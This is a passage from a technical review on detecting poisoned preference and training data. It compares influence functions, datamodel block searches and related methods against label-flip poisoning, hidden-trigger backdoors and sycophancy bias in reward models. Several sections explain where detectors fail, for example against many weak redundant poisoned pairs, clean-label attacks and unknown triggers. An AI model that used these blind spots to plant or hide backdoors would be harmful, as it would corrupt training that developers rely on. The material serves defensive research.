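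The reward model was Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter for four passes through the data. The target function was the loss on validation pairs that would expose the bias. These were either 2,629 pairs in which the better response was shorter or 171 pairs in which it was less sycophantic. The table gives the AUC of the influence scores and of four simpler detectors.

| Detector | Length flips | Sycophancy flips |
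|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance to nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from validation pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |

The last two detectors measure how unusual a pair's representation in the reward model is compared with those of the validation pairs. The team also showed GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro three examples and then asked them which response was better. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence scores caught 5.3% more of the length flips and 14.8% more of the sycophancy flips than GPT-4o did.

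These rival methods are rather weak comparisons for length bias, because a much simpler rule does better than most of them. Every flipped pair has a longer preferred response, so flagging all such pairs catches every flip. It also flags the clean pairs whose preferred response is longer. These are probably between 61% and 72% of the clean data, judging by the validation pairs and the number of labels the team had to flip. That gives the rule an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70. Influence scores still beat it, but by a smaller margin than they beat most of the methods in the table.

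### How compression makes the scores affordable

The LoRA adapter has 42 million trainable parameters, so the gradient of one pair takes up 160 megabytes and the gradients of 100,000 pairs take up 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues shrink each gradient in three steps:

1. Shuffle its entries into a random order, using the same order for every pair.
2. Multiply each entry by +1 or −1, chosen at random but again the same for every pair.
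3. Divide the result into 65,536 equal bins and add up the entries in each bin.

The influence formula needs only dot products between gradients, which the compression approximately preserves. When two compressed gradients are multiplied, corresponding entries have been given the same sign, so the signs cancel. Unrelated entries in the same bin also get multiplied, but their signs are random, so these terms average to zero.

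Each compressed gradient takes up 256 kilobytes, so 100,000 fit in 24.4 gigabytes. Compressing them took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores took 92 seconds. DataInf, the method this approach builds on, took 28.8 hours without compression and had almost the same AUCs (0.794 for length and 0.715 for sycophancy). Because scoring is so quick, a developer who has stored the gradients can try several validation sets with little extra computation.

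### What an AUC of 0.80 means for a reviewer

An AUC summarizes the whole ranking, but a reviewer has to pick a threshold. When Min and colleagues set the threshold to catch 80% of the flipped labels, they also flagged 33.6% of the clean pairs in the length test and 51.1% in the sycophancy test. The first two columns below convert these rates to counts for 15,000 pairs. The third shows the counts when only 0.5% of labels are false, assuming the length detector works equally well at that rate.

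| | Length, 6.56% flipped | Sycophancy, 4.17% flipped | Length detector, 0.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 984 | 626 | 75 |
| Flips caught | 787 | 500 | 60 |
| False alarms | 4,709 | 7,345 | 5,015 |
| Share of flagged pairs that are flips | 14% | 6% | 1.2% |

A reviewer reading the length list would find one planted flip in every seven pairs, compared with one in 15 in a random sample. The sycophancy list raises the rate only from one in 24 to one in 16. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which is enough for some attacks on preference data to work, the reviewer would read about 85 pairs to find each flip.

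Deleting everything on the length list without review would remove 37% of the data and reduce the share of false labels from 6.6% to 2.1%. That might be enough to stop an attack that needs 4–5% of the data, but probably not one that needs only a couple of hundred pairs, because 197 flips would remain.

A shorter list of flagged pairs contains a higher share of flipped labels but misses more of them. This trade-off can be severe. In *The Alignment Illusion*, two of the detectors for poisoned image preferences had AUCs of 0.657 and 0.670. When false alarms were limited to 5% of clean pairs, they caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, compared with 5% for random flagging.

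### Real labels and retraining

Some of the false alarms are useful, because the original dataset already contained bad labels. Min and colleagues scored the data without planting any flips. Four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, then judged the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the original labels. With the length validation set, they disagreed with 47 of the 100 flagged labels and 13 of the random ones. With the sycophancy set, they disagreed with 55 and 33.

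This is the best evidence that the scores find real labelling problems, not just artificial ones. But the 100 flagged pairs are the top 0.7% of the list, where precision should be highest. The annotators also judged a third of the random sycophancy labels wrong, which suggests many of these cases were matters of taste.

The team then reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs in the planted data and retrained. In the length experiment, reversing 9.84% of all labels raised accuracy on the validation pairs with short answers from 49.9% to 64.1%, above the 58.5% reached with the original labels. They suggest that the corrections also removed biases already in the data. The gain may also come from fitting the labels to the validation pairs, since the team used the same pairs to choose which labels to reverse and to measure the improvement. Accuracy on pairs with long answers fell from 44.9%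 to 38.1%.

The length result is also hard to interpret because the reward models were so inaccurate. Even the model trained on the original labels agreed with the annotators only 49% of the time across the two validation sets combined, no better than guessing. The sycophancy models had more typical accuracy. Reversing 6.26% of the labels in that experiment raised the number of correct answers from 206 to 225 out of 321, a modest gain if it holds up on new data.

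### What the flips show about coordination

In each experiment, all the planted flips pushed the reward model in the same direction. Additive scores handle this case well because similar false labels have similar gradients and get similar scores. They can therefore catch a consistent bias, whether it comes from one annotator or a group following the same instructions.

A second experiment supports this. Min and colleagues simulated a non-expert who gave the wrong weights to four qualities of an answer and labelled 8,218 pairs, and an expert who labelled only 432. They scored the non-expert's pairs against the expert's, split them at the median score, and fitted a linear classifier to find which qualities separated the two halves. Replacing the non-expert's weights with the classifier's raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%, from a starting point of about 73%. Thousands of scores can reveal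 a consistent bias even if the individual scores are quite noisy.

Masking was probably mild in these tests. Thousands of honest pairs also affect what the reward model learns about length, so it cannot fit the false labels without fitting some honest ones worse. The false labels therefore keep sizeable gradients, like the surprising votes on the chatbot leaderboard and unlike poisoned pairs with a trigger.

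The approximation inside DataInf may also help. With $v_j$ for the gradient of pair $j$ and $\lambda$ for a small constant, it replaces the inverse curvature by

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( I - \frac{v_j v_j^\top}{\lambda + v_j^\top v_j} \right)$$

DataInf inverts each pair's curvature separately and then averages the results. Twenty identical poisoned pairs among 15,000 can therefore reduce their own scores by at most 20/15,000, or 0.13%, whereas the exact inverse can shrink them severely. In the earlier example with 20 identical pairs, each unusual honest pair scored 17 times as high as a poisoned one. Without the curvature effect, the ratio falls to about 8. DataInf is thus a less accurate estimate of influence but hides the poison less. The remaining gap comes from the poisoned pairs' small gradients, which DataInf does not correct.

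These experiments do not test coordinated poisoning as defined here. The team measured how well the scores ranked the flipped labels but did not compare the sum of those labels' scores with the effect of removing them all, so the size of the joint effect is unknown. They also did not build a group whose members were harmless separately. A direct test would need to build such a group, confirm it by retraining with parts of it missing, and then measure where its members ranked.

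### The validation set decides what the scores can find

The AUC for length flips fell from 0.800 to 0.202 when the short-answer validation pairs were replaced with pairs whose better response was the longer one. An AUC that far below 0.5 means most of the flips had moved to the bottom of the list. Reversing the list would raise the AUC to 0.798, so the scores still separated flips from other pairs almost as well, but the developer would have looked at the wrong end. Using both kinds of validation pair worked, though less well than using only short-answer pairs.

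The source of the validation pairs also matters. Min and colleagues used 145 validation pairs with short preferred answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset that has more varied prompts and uses responses from a newer model. The AUC fell to 0.620, about the same as when using the reward model's own confidence, which needs no validation data. The small sample does not explain the drop, because 50 pairs from the original dataset worked nearly as well as 2,629. A developer therefore needs few trusted pairs, but they have to match both the training data and the suspected fault.

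A backdoor is harder because the fault does not appear in ordinary validation pairs at all. Suppose a linear reward model has a weight $u$ for harmful responses in general and an extra weight $w$ that applies only when the trigger is present. A poisoned pair pushes both weights up equally, but clean pairs hold $u$ down. Solving for the new balance after removing one poisoned pair gives

$$\frac{\text{change in } u}{\text{change in } w} = \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

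where $C$ is the curvature that the clean pairs supply along $u$, and $\lambda$ now stands for the curvature of the penalty on $w$. If $C$ is 100 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the general weight moves a thousandth as far as the trigger weight. The loss on clean validation pairs depends only on $u$, so the poisoned pair's influence score is almost zero.

The poisoned pair's near-zero score is correct, since removing the pair would leave ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Even if the effects of the poisoned pairs were exactly additive, their sum would still be close to zero, so neither a better way of combining scores nor a more exact influence function would help.

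A cruder score that omits the curvature correction might do better here. It compares the poisoned pair's gradient with the gradient of the clean validation loss, and the result is clearly non-zero because the pair's gradient points equally along $u$ and $w$. This score overstates the pair's effect on clean behaviour but could still expose the pair. The signal would weaken once the reward model had learned the poison, because the pair's gradient would then be small.

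*Concept Influence* (2026) attributes a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a concept, instead of the loss on particular test examples. A developer could then search for preference pairs that promote compliance with harmful requests without writing the perfect validation set. But the developer still has to name the behaviour, so an unexpected one, such as praise for a particular company, could go unnoticed.

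### When the defender already has the trigger

Knowing the trigger solves the problem of choosing a target, but the scores can still fail. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models to imitate answers to 5,000 instructions, rather than training them on preference pairs. Of these examples, 5% contained a trigger word and an answer with altered sentiment. The backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered test prompts. For each of those prompts, the team ranked the training examples with several attribution methods.

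The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is about 0.05 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

| Method | Llama-2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| DataInf | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| LESS (normalised gradients) | 0.087 | 0.113 | 0.048 |
| RepT (hidden states and their gradients) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

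The three gradient methods performed close to chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to the strong similarity between clean and poisoned examples. They also found that short answers have larger gradients, which distorts the dot products between gradients. DataInf did much better in tests by Min and colleagues. Li and colleagues traced one test prompt at a time, while Min and colleagues compared each training pair with the combined gradient of many validation pairs. Combining gradients averages out some of the noise, which may explain the better result.

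RepT, their own method, compares examples by the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt and the gradient at the start of the answer. It also scores each example separately, so separate scoring does not explain why the other methods failed. The test favoured RepT because every poisoned prompt began with the same word, which probably affected every hidden state in a similar way.

RepT's scores are cosine similarities, so, like the rescaled gradients of Sindlinger and colleagues, they cannot be summed to predict a group's effect. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports that cosine-based scores consistently beat DataInf and other dot-product methods in its experiments. The best scores for finding bad data are therefore often ones that cannot be used to predict group effects by addition.

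Influence scores can also be manipulated. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed this for simple classifiers whose training the attacker controls.

### Harmful behaviour in real preference data

Some of the most informative recent tests use faults that nobody planted. One such fault appeared in OLMo 2 7B, which belongs to a family of open language models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. During DPO, the model learned to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only when the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The instruction works much like an attacker's trigger.

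*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, traces this behaviour to individual preference pairs. The method averages the difference in activations between the model's harmful answers after DPO and its refusals before DPO. It then computes the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair, and ranks the pairs by how closely the direction of this difference matches that of the average.

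Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%. Both beat a language-model judge and a gradient method adapted from LESS, although those two did better when the fewest pairs were removed. The highest-ranked pairs mostly had harmful or explicit prompts, with a compliant answer preferred over a refusal. So individual scores can find a useful group of pairs even when the behaviour depends on a feature of the prompt, provided the developer has seen the behaviour and the responsible pairs visibly resemble it.

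Twenty language models had written the responses, and removing all data from the worst four worked even better, with an 84% reduction. Goodfire doesn't control for the difference in size between this removal and the 30,000 removals, so the advantage may come partly from deleting more data. The result still supports checking data suppliers as well as individual pairs.

The same kind of score failed on a behaviour spread across the whole dataset. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often OLMo 3 7B drops a correct answer when the user objects. DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. Yet only 11 of about 260,000 pairs contained a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model giving in wrongly.

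The cause was which models wrote the responses. In half of the data, a large model wrote every preferred response and a small model wrote every rejected one. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing all their labels lowered the rate to 0.6%.

Filtering out up to 60,000 pairs with Goodfire's method did not reduce the behaviour. This doesn't prove that the ranking was bad, because Blank and colleagues also found that about 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect. Removing 60,000 leaves around 200,000, so no ranking could have succeeded unless a few pairs contributed far more to the behaviour than the rest. A second scoring method did not identify any such pairs, since training on its top 25,000 gave almost the same result as training on a random 25,000.

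This is probably the closest that real preference data has come to containing a coordinated group. Each pair looks harmless and removing any modest number changes nothing, but together the pairs nearly triple the rate of an unwanted behaviour. This fits the warning by Clarke and colleagues that judging examples in isolation can underestimate what a model learns from a dataset. Testing whole sources, by swapping one of the models that wrote the responses, would have revealed the cause quickly.

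The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes the same contrast in data that models learn to imitate. In one test, attribution methods found harmful examples mixed into benign ones. On most naturally occurring behaviours, none of them beat random removal. For example, filtering out 10% of the documents did not make the model use the phrase "Your feelings are valid" less, even though fewer than 0.2% of documents contained its key words. Success on planted examples is therefore weak evidence that attribution will work on a behaviour with many redundant sources.

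### Detectors that read the content of a pair

Another approach is to ignore influence and ask whether the preferred response looks worse than the rejected one. SAFER, the method that Shi and colleagues used to choose labels for poisoning, can also clean a dataset in this way. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The procedure has four steps:

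1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations of a reward model.
2. Find the features that differ most between preferred and rejected responses in safety data.
3. Ask GPT-4o how relevant the top features are to safety, and keep the 32 with the highest rating.
4. Score each pair by how much more its preferred response activates the safe features, and how much less the unsafe ones, than its rejected response does.

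Retraining the reward model without the lowest-scoring pairs improved its safety. This improvement measures the benefit of the cleaning, not the share of false labels found, so it can't be compared directly with the AUCs above.

SAFER's one clear advantage for detecting backdoors is that a pair that falsely prefers a harmful response should score low even if nobody knows the trigger and no validation set contains it. This is because swapping the two responses in a pair reverses the sign of its score. But the features come from a reward model that may itself have learned from the poison, and the method can detect only the kind of fault its features describe. It would probably miss pairs that promote a brand, and would find little in the neutral-looking OLMo 3 pairs.

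*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead applies sparse autoencoders to the finished reward model to find features that make its preferences flip after trivial changes to the text. This could reveal a backdoor in a downloaded reward model when the developer has no training data to score.

Reading the pairs does not help detect poisoning if their labels are correct. *DPOison-VL* (2026) studies an attack on models that process both images and text. The attack alters the images but leaves each preference correct. Filters that look for unusual examples in the model's feature space separated poisoned pairs from clean ones poorly, and two of them found only a small fraction of the poisoned pairs.

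*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes the $K$ pairs with the highest impact before DPO, or gives them less weight, without having to identify the false labels. The method relies on how a flip changes the gradient. If a pair's margin $m$ is linear in the model's parameters, flipping its label changes the gradient from $-(1-\sigma(m))\nabla m$ to $\sigma(m)\nabla m$. The difference is $\nabla m$, which doesn't depend on the current parameters, so a defender can bound in advance how far any one flip can push training. This should help against an attacker who relies on a few powerful pairs, but less against one who uses many weak pairs, since each would fall below the cut-off.

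### Tracing a label through reinforcement learning

Most of these methods stop at the reward model or at DPO. With reinforcement learning, a false label changes the reward model's parameters $\phi$, and these change the language model's parameters $\theta$. The effect of giving pair $i$ slightly more weight $\varepsilon_i$ on some behaviour $J$ of the final model is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\varepsilon_i} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\,\frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon_i}$$

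The last factor is the ordinary influence function for the reward model. The middle factor is difficult because it describes how the entire reinforcement learning run responds to a small change in the rewards, including changes in the text the model generates and then trains on.

The middle factor is simple in the earlier log-odds formula for two possible responses. A label's effect on the final log-odds of a harmful answer is its effect on the reward margin divided by the penalty strength $\beta$, so a developer only needs to attribute the margin. Real runs depart from this formula when the language model rarely writes the harmful answer.

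Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, apply attribution during reinforcement learning. During PPO, they compare the gradient from each response the model writes with the gradient from a validation set of good worked solutions. They discard responses whose gradients oppose the validation gradient and give more weight to the most helpful ones. This method beat ordinary PPO on nearly all their tests of mathematical, physical and social reasoning.

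The method scores the model's own responses, not the human labels used to train the reward model. It could discard a harmful response that a poisoned reward model had rewarded, but only if the validation set contained examples against that behaviour. Even then, the false labels would remain in the preference data. A developer could combine the two stages by pairing such a response with a harmless answer to the same prompt, then scoring the preference labels by their influence on the reward margin between the two. If the prompt happened to contain the trigger, the pair would also supply the missing validation example.

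Sanderson and colleagues note that when a program checks the answers, training uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to poison at that stage.

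## Finding poisoned groups by reading many additive scores together

One way to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger is to search the matrix of scores mentioned earlier, which uses each of the $n$ training examples as a target in turn. Poisoned examples that support one another should appear as a block of positive entries. This search needs no validation set, unlike the detector that Min and colleagues tested.

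Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues built a detector on this idea and tested it on image classifiers (*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, 2023). Their results are the strongest evidence that additive scores can expose a poisoned group, but nobody seems to have run such a test on preference data.

### Why a block is easier to see than its members

Adding up a block helps because random errors tend to cancel while a shared effect accumulates. Suppose the errors in the fitted weights are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Among 50,000 scores for one target, the largest error is usually a little above 4, so a poisoned example needs a weight above 4 to stand out. But 750 poisoned examples form a block of 562,500 entries. Even if each true weight is 0.01, the block adds up to 5,625, which is 7.5 times its standard error of 750.

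A defender who already suspected those 750 examples would see the effect clearly. Searching for them is harder because there are so many possible groups that some will have large totals by chance. A standard bound on how large a total chance can produce implies that the poisoned block should have the largest total once its average weight exceeds about 0.12. For a block of 20 examples, the threshold is about 0.94. Reading the scores together therefore helps most with large groups whose members have weak individual effects.

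### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues call any yes-or-no property of an input a feature, so a trigger is a feature and so is having cat ears. They measure a feature's strength by the slope of its dose-response curve. Let $g(k)$ be the average margin on examples with the feature when $k$ of the training examples have it. The strength at $k$ is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

In one demonstration, researchers put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same label. They then trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The margin on images with the square rose steadily with the number of such images in the training set, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

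The detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature among features shared by the same number of examples. In support, the paper points out that a successful backdoor's curve must be steep somewhere, because the margin on triggered inputs is low without the poison and high with all of it. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger.

Datamodel weights can estimate the strength of any proposed group. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of example $i$ in the datamodel for example $j$. For a group $G$ of $p$ examples,

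$$\text{strength of } G \approx \frac{1}{p} \sum_{j \in G} \left[ \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i \in G} W_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-p} \sum_{i \notin G} W_{ij} \right]$$

The bracket compares the average support that example $j$ gets from inside the group with the average from outside. It takes the difference because every training subset has the same size, so including another group member means leaving out one other example.

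For a fixed group size, the strongest group is the one that maximises

$$\sum_{i \in G} \sum_{j \in G} W_{ij} - \frac{p}{n} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in G} W_{ij}$$

The first term is the block's total. The second is the average support that a random group of $p$ examples would give to the same targets. So the problem is to find the submatrix with the largest total after this correction.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned examples are the unique best group if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a wide enough gap. With 750 poisoned examples among 50,000, the gap must exceed about 22,000 times the datamodel's root-mean-square error, multiplied by an unspecified constant. This condition is demanding, so the case for the detector rests on its experiments.

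### The search

Finding the heaviest submatrix exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Even a simplified version took a commercial solver several days. Khaddaj and colleagues use a local search instead:

1. Train 100,000 models on random subsets and fit a datamodel for every training image.
2. Choose a group size and start from a random group of that size.
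3. Swap one image in the group for one outside it, always choosing the swap that adds most to the corrected total, and stop when no swap helps.
4. Repeat this from 1,000 random starts for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120.
5. Score each image by how often it ends up in a final group, with more credit for small groups.
6. Delete the highest-scoring 10% of images and retrain.

The defender does not need to know how many examples the attacker poisoned, because the final score combines all ten sizes.

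### Eight attacks on an image classifier

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a small image network. In four of the eight settings, the attacker added a trigger and changed the label. In the other four, the attacker poisoned only images that already belonged to the chosen class, so every label stayed correct.

The table's "poison known" column gives the AUC when the group in the strength formula is the true set of poisoned images. A defender could not compute this, but it shows whether the matrix contains the signal. The last two columns give the share of triggered test images that the model classified correctly before and after the clean-up.

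| Attack | Poisoned share | AUC, poison known | AUC, search | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, first trigger | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.943 | 20% | 85% |
| False labels, first trigger | 5% | 0.609 | 0.923 (see below) | 13% | 83% |
| False labels, second trigger | 1.5% | 0.980 | 0.744 | 50% | 84% |
| False labels, second trigger | 5% | 0.977 | 0.802 | 11% | 84% |
| Correct labels, altered images | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.934 | 76% | 84% |
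| Correct labels, altered images | 5% | 0.999 | 0.932 | 42% | 85% |
| Correct labels, trigger only | 5% | 0.970 | 0.911 | 72% | 84% |
| Correct labels, trigger only | 10% | 0.983 | 0.955 | 52% | 85% |

The clean-up almost eliminated the backdoor in every setting and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. This is a good result for a method that required no knowledge of the trigger and no confirmed poisoned images. The search was weakest with the second trigger, where the AUC was 0.744 and 0.802, compared with about 0.98 when the poison was known. The matrix contained the signal in those cases, but the local search found only part of it.

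Most of the deleted images were clean. At 1.5% poison, the defender deletes 5,000 images, at most 750 of them poisoned, so at least 85% of the deletions are mistakes. An earlier defence by Charles Jin, Melinda Sun and Martin Rinard needs less compute and did slightly better in six of the eight settings. It assumes that poisoned examples do not help a model on clean data. The matrix method was clearly better in the other two settings, where the poisoned images kept their correct labels and were changed only by adding a trigger. With 10% poison, the attack still succeeded 26% of the time after the earlier defence, compared with 3% after the matrix method.

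The search only needs poisoned examples to have larger weights on one another than other examples do, which can happen whether the poisoned examples are redundant or work only together. The scores do not need to add up to the true group effect. Khaddaj and colleagues measured the effect of deletion by retraining, as any defender would have to.

The matrix might also help to separate poison from the clean data it depends on, though the paper does not test this. A clean example that a backdoor depends on should have positive weights on the poisoned examples, but there is no reason to expect the poisoned examples to have positive weights on it. Datamodels record these two directions separately. An influence function applied to training losses gives the same number for both, so it would not show the difference.

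### When more poison made no difference

The 0.609 in the table is the most informative failure. It comes from the first trigger at 5% poison, where the training set contained 2,500 poisoned images and a random half of the data almost always contained between 1,180 and 1,320 of them. The backdoor was already at full strength throughout that range, so the model's output barely changed with the number of poisoned images, and the trigger was no longer the strongest feature. Even when the group was exactly the poisoned images, the weights hardly separated them from clean ones.

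Khaddaj and colleagues then trained on random subsets containing 30% of the data, each with about 750 poisoned images. The AUC with the poison known rose from 0.609 to 0.993. The search result in the table comes from this second matrix.

The failure exposes a gap in the argument for the strongest-feature assumption. A successful backdoor's curve must be steep somewhere between no poison and all of it, but a datamodel measures the slope only near the dose set by the sampling fraction. A defender can't choose that fraction from the poisoned share alone. The other three attacks with 5% poison didn't have this problem at the same sampling fraction, and their AUCs were between 0.970 and 0.999 with the poison known. Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the failure by plotting the output against the number of poisoned images, which requires knowing which images are poisoned. A defender would have to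 try several fractions, or mix them in one pool of models as Lin and colleagues did.

### The same data with an innocent explanation

No detector can separate a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions. To illustrate this, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto cat images, and a classifier learned to associate hats with cats. The altered images looked plausible and their labels were correct. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could change a classifier's answer to "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with its training data.

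Suppose 1% of a dataset shows cats in hats. An attacker may have added them, or people may like photographing cats in hats. If the files are identical in both cases, any algorithm gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them.

Every defence therefore relies on an assumption about the attack or the data. Some assume that poisoned examples produce different activations in the model from clean ones, and others assume that the trigger is small. Methods that certify a model against any attack of a given size assume that the model can reach good accuracy using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that this holds for real datasets, where many useful features appear in only a few examples.

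Preference data also contains many rare but legitimate features. Suppose that in 200 pairs about fasting, the preferred answer is one that most annotators would rank lower. These preferences may come from paid attackers or from people who fast and know the subject better. In both cases, the pairs share a feature of the prompt, contradict the majority and support one another in the matrix. If their effect is strong, a search for the strongest feature may flag the pairs first.

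The standard reward model already has trouble with such groups. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the Bradley–Terry model implicitly assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, whereas real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that disagreement between annotators often has structure. It also considers whether working conditions shift an annotator's judgements. If they do, honest labels from the same session could form a block too.

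Treating mutual support as a sign of poisoning can also remove good data, as a related problem in search shows. Some chatbots retrieve passages from a collection of documents before answering, and an attacker can plant several passages that make the same false claim. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, remove the group of retrieved passages that agree most closely with one another and with the question. When at least one planted passage had reached the model, this cut attack success from 58% to 17%. But it also cut accuracy on clean questions from 33% to 19%, because true passages about the same fact also agree with one another. Across seven ways of representing the text, the AUC for telling attacked questions from clean ones was only 0.66 to 0.74.

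The indistinguishability argument limits what a defender can infer about where preference pairs came from, but their origin doesn't always matter. If a block of pairs teaches a model to help with violent crimes whenever a certain word appears, a developer should remove it whoever wrote it. Cases are harder when the behaviour, such as favouring a company or a political party, would be acceptable unless someone had paid for the preference. To settle these cases, a developer needs information from outside the labels, such as who submitted them and whether similar people independently agree.

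### What other methods need to know beforehand

A defender who has seen the attack work, or has caught part of it, can avoid the full matrix. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, address the small gradients of poisoned examples that a model has already learned. They rescale every gradient to length 1. Their main score adds up the cosine similarity between the gradient of a training example, $g_i$, and that of the target, $g_t$, over saved stages $c$ of the training run:

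$$\text{score}(i) \propto \sum_{c} \eta_c \, \frac{g_i^{(c)} \cdot g_t^{(c)}}{\|g_i^{(c)}\| \, \|g_t^{(c)}\|}$$

where $\eta_c$ is the learning rate at that stage. Including early stages helps because the model had not yet learned the poison.

In a deliberately easy test, 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes were added to 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes. Networks trained on this mixture classified every new handwritten zero as an aeroplane. None of four standard methods consistently ranked the added zeros among the five most influential training images, but the rescaled versions did.

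Rescaling also helps with the 20 identical preference pairs discussed earlier, where each unusual honest pair scored 17 times as high as a poisoned one. Rescaling the training gradients in the influence function reduces the ratio to about 2, and dropping the curvature correction as well reduces it to 1.

To find which input is under attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd score the training set against every input in a test collection and look for inputs with an unusual number of very high scores. Once they have a target, they delete its highest-scoring training examples, retrain, and repeat until the model's answer changes. In a test with a known target and 50 poisoned sentences among about 67,000, this removed 99.6% of the poison and 0.02% of the clean data. The test collection must include an attacked input, though, so a collection of ordinary prompts would not expose a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

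Repeated retraining is a sensible way to deal with redundant poison, but stopping at the first success can leave some of the poison in the data. In an attack on image classifiers, the procedure stopped after removing 65% of it. If an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples to work, the remaining ones may fall just short of that number, and a few more in a later batch could bring the behaviour back. Hammoudeh and Lowd also expect the method to work less well when poison makes up as much as 10% of the data, because the poisoned examples are then too common to count as outliers.

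*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs only one input on which the defender has seen the attack work. The method scores each training example's influence on that input, alters the input, for example by blurring the image and giving it a random label, and then computes the scores again. The scores of poisoned examples should fall after nearly every alteration, while those of clean examples follow no clear pattern. Deleting the flagged images and retraining brought attack success below 5% in each of six combinations of attack and dataset. Using only EK-FAC, the influence function underlying the method, did so in three. At most 37% of the flagged images were poisoned, and in one case only 2% were.

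One of the six results shows how misleading an AUC can be. The detector's AUC was 0.38, worse than chance, and it flagged only 19% of the poisoned images. But those images did nearly all the damage. Deleting what the detector flagged stopped the attack completely, while deleting the other 81% of the poison left attack success at 100%.

The researchers also tried using a known poisoned training image as the target instead of an affected test image. On CIFAR-10, the attack then still succeeded 100% of the time after the clean-up. They attribute this to poisoned examples influencing one another less than they jointly influence the attacked input. The matrix method may have the same problem because it uses only training examples as targets. If the poisoned examples all influence the same input outside the training set but have little effect on one another, the matrix may contain no strong block.

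Reading the scores for several targets together still helped when the defender had more affected inputs. With ten affected inputs, averaging the EK-FAC scores gave a list of images, 27% of which were poisoned. Keeping only images that scored highly across the affected inputs raised this share to 49%, and the list still contained 97% of the poisoned images.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts with confirmed poisoned examples and does not measure influence. A separate network turns each image into a list of features, and the method flags an image if its features resemble those of confirmed poison more than those of verified clean images. With two poisoned and 20 clean images, it found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in each of nine CIFAR-10 settings, but 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean. It was less effective against backdoor attacks, whose success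 rate fell from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

| Method | What the defender needs | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues | A trigger that is the strongest feature at the chosen sampling fraction | 100,000 training runs |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | A test collection that includes an attacked input | Gradients at several stages of training, then retraining |
| *Δ-Influence* | One input on which the attack has worked | Influence scores for altered copies, then retraining |
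| Han and colleagues | About two confirmed poisoned images and 20 clean ones | One feature network, then a four-minute scan |

For preference data, the affected input could come from a complaint about a strange answer, and confirmed poisoned pairs could come from an investigation of a dishonest annotator. SAGE would need a new feature network for text. It also assumes that the poisoned examples resemble one another, which might not be true of pairs that all favour one company but cover unrelated topics.

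### Could smaller models cut the cost?

Khaddaj and colleagues needed about a day on 16 GPUs to train 100,000 image classifiers for each setting. If a reward model takes one hour to train on one GPU, training 100,000 of them would take more than 11 years of GPU time. Computing the matrix with a smaller proxy model would reduce this time.

Ordinary data often affects small and large models in similar ways. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different mixes of data. The mixes that gave a 57-million-parameter model a lower loss generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, although the small model used 175 times less computation. With 370 times less computation, the agreement weakened on two of the six test sets. At the 175-fold reduction, 100,000 proxy runs would use as much computation as about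 570 full-size runs, which is still a lot for a routine check.

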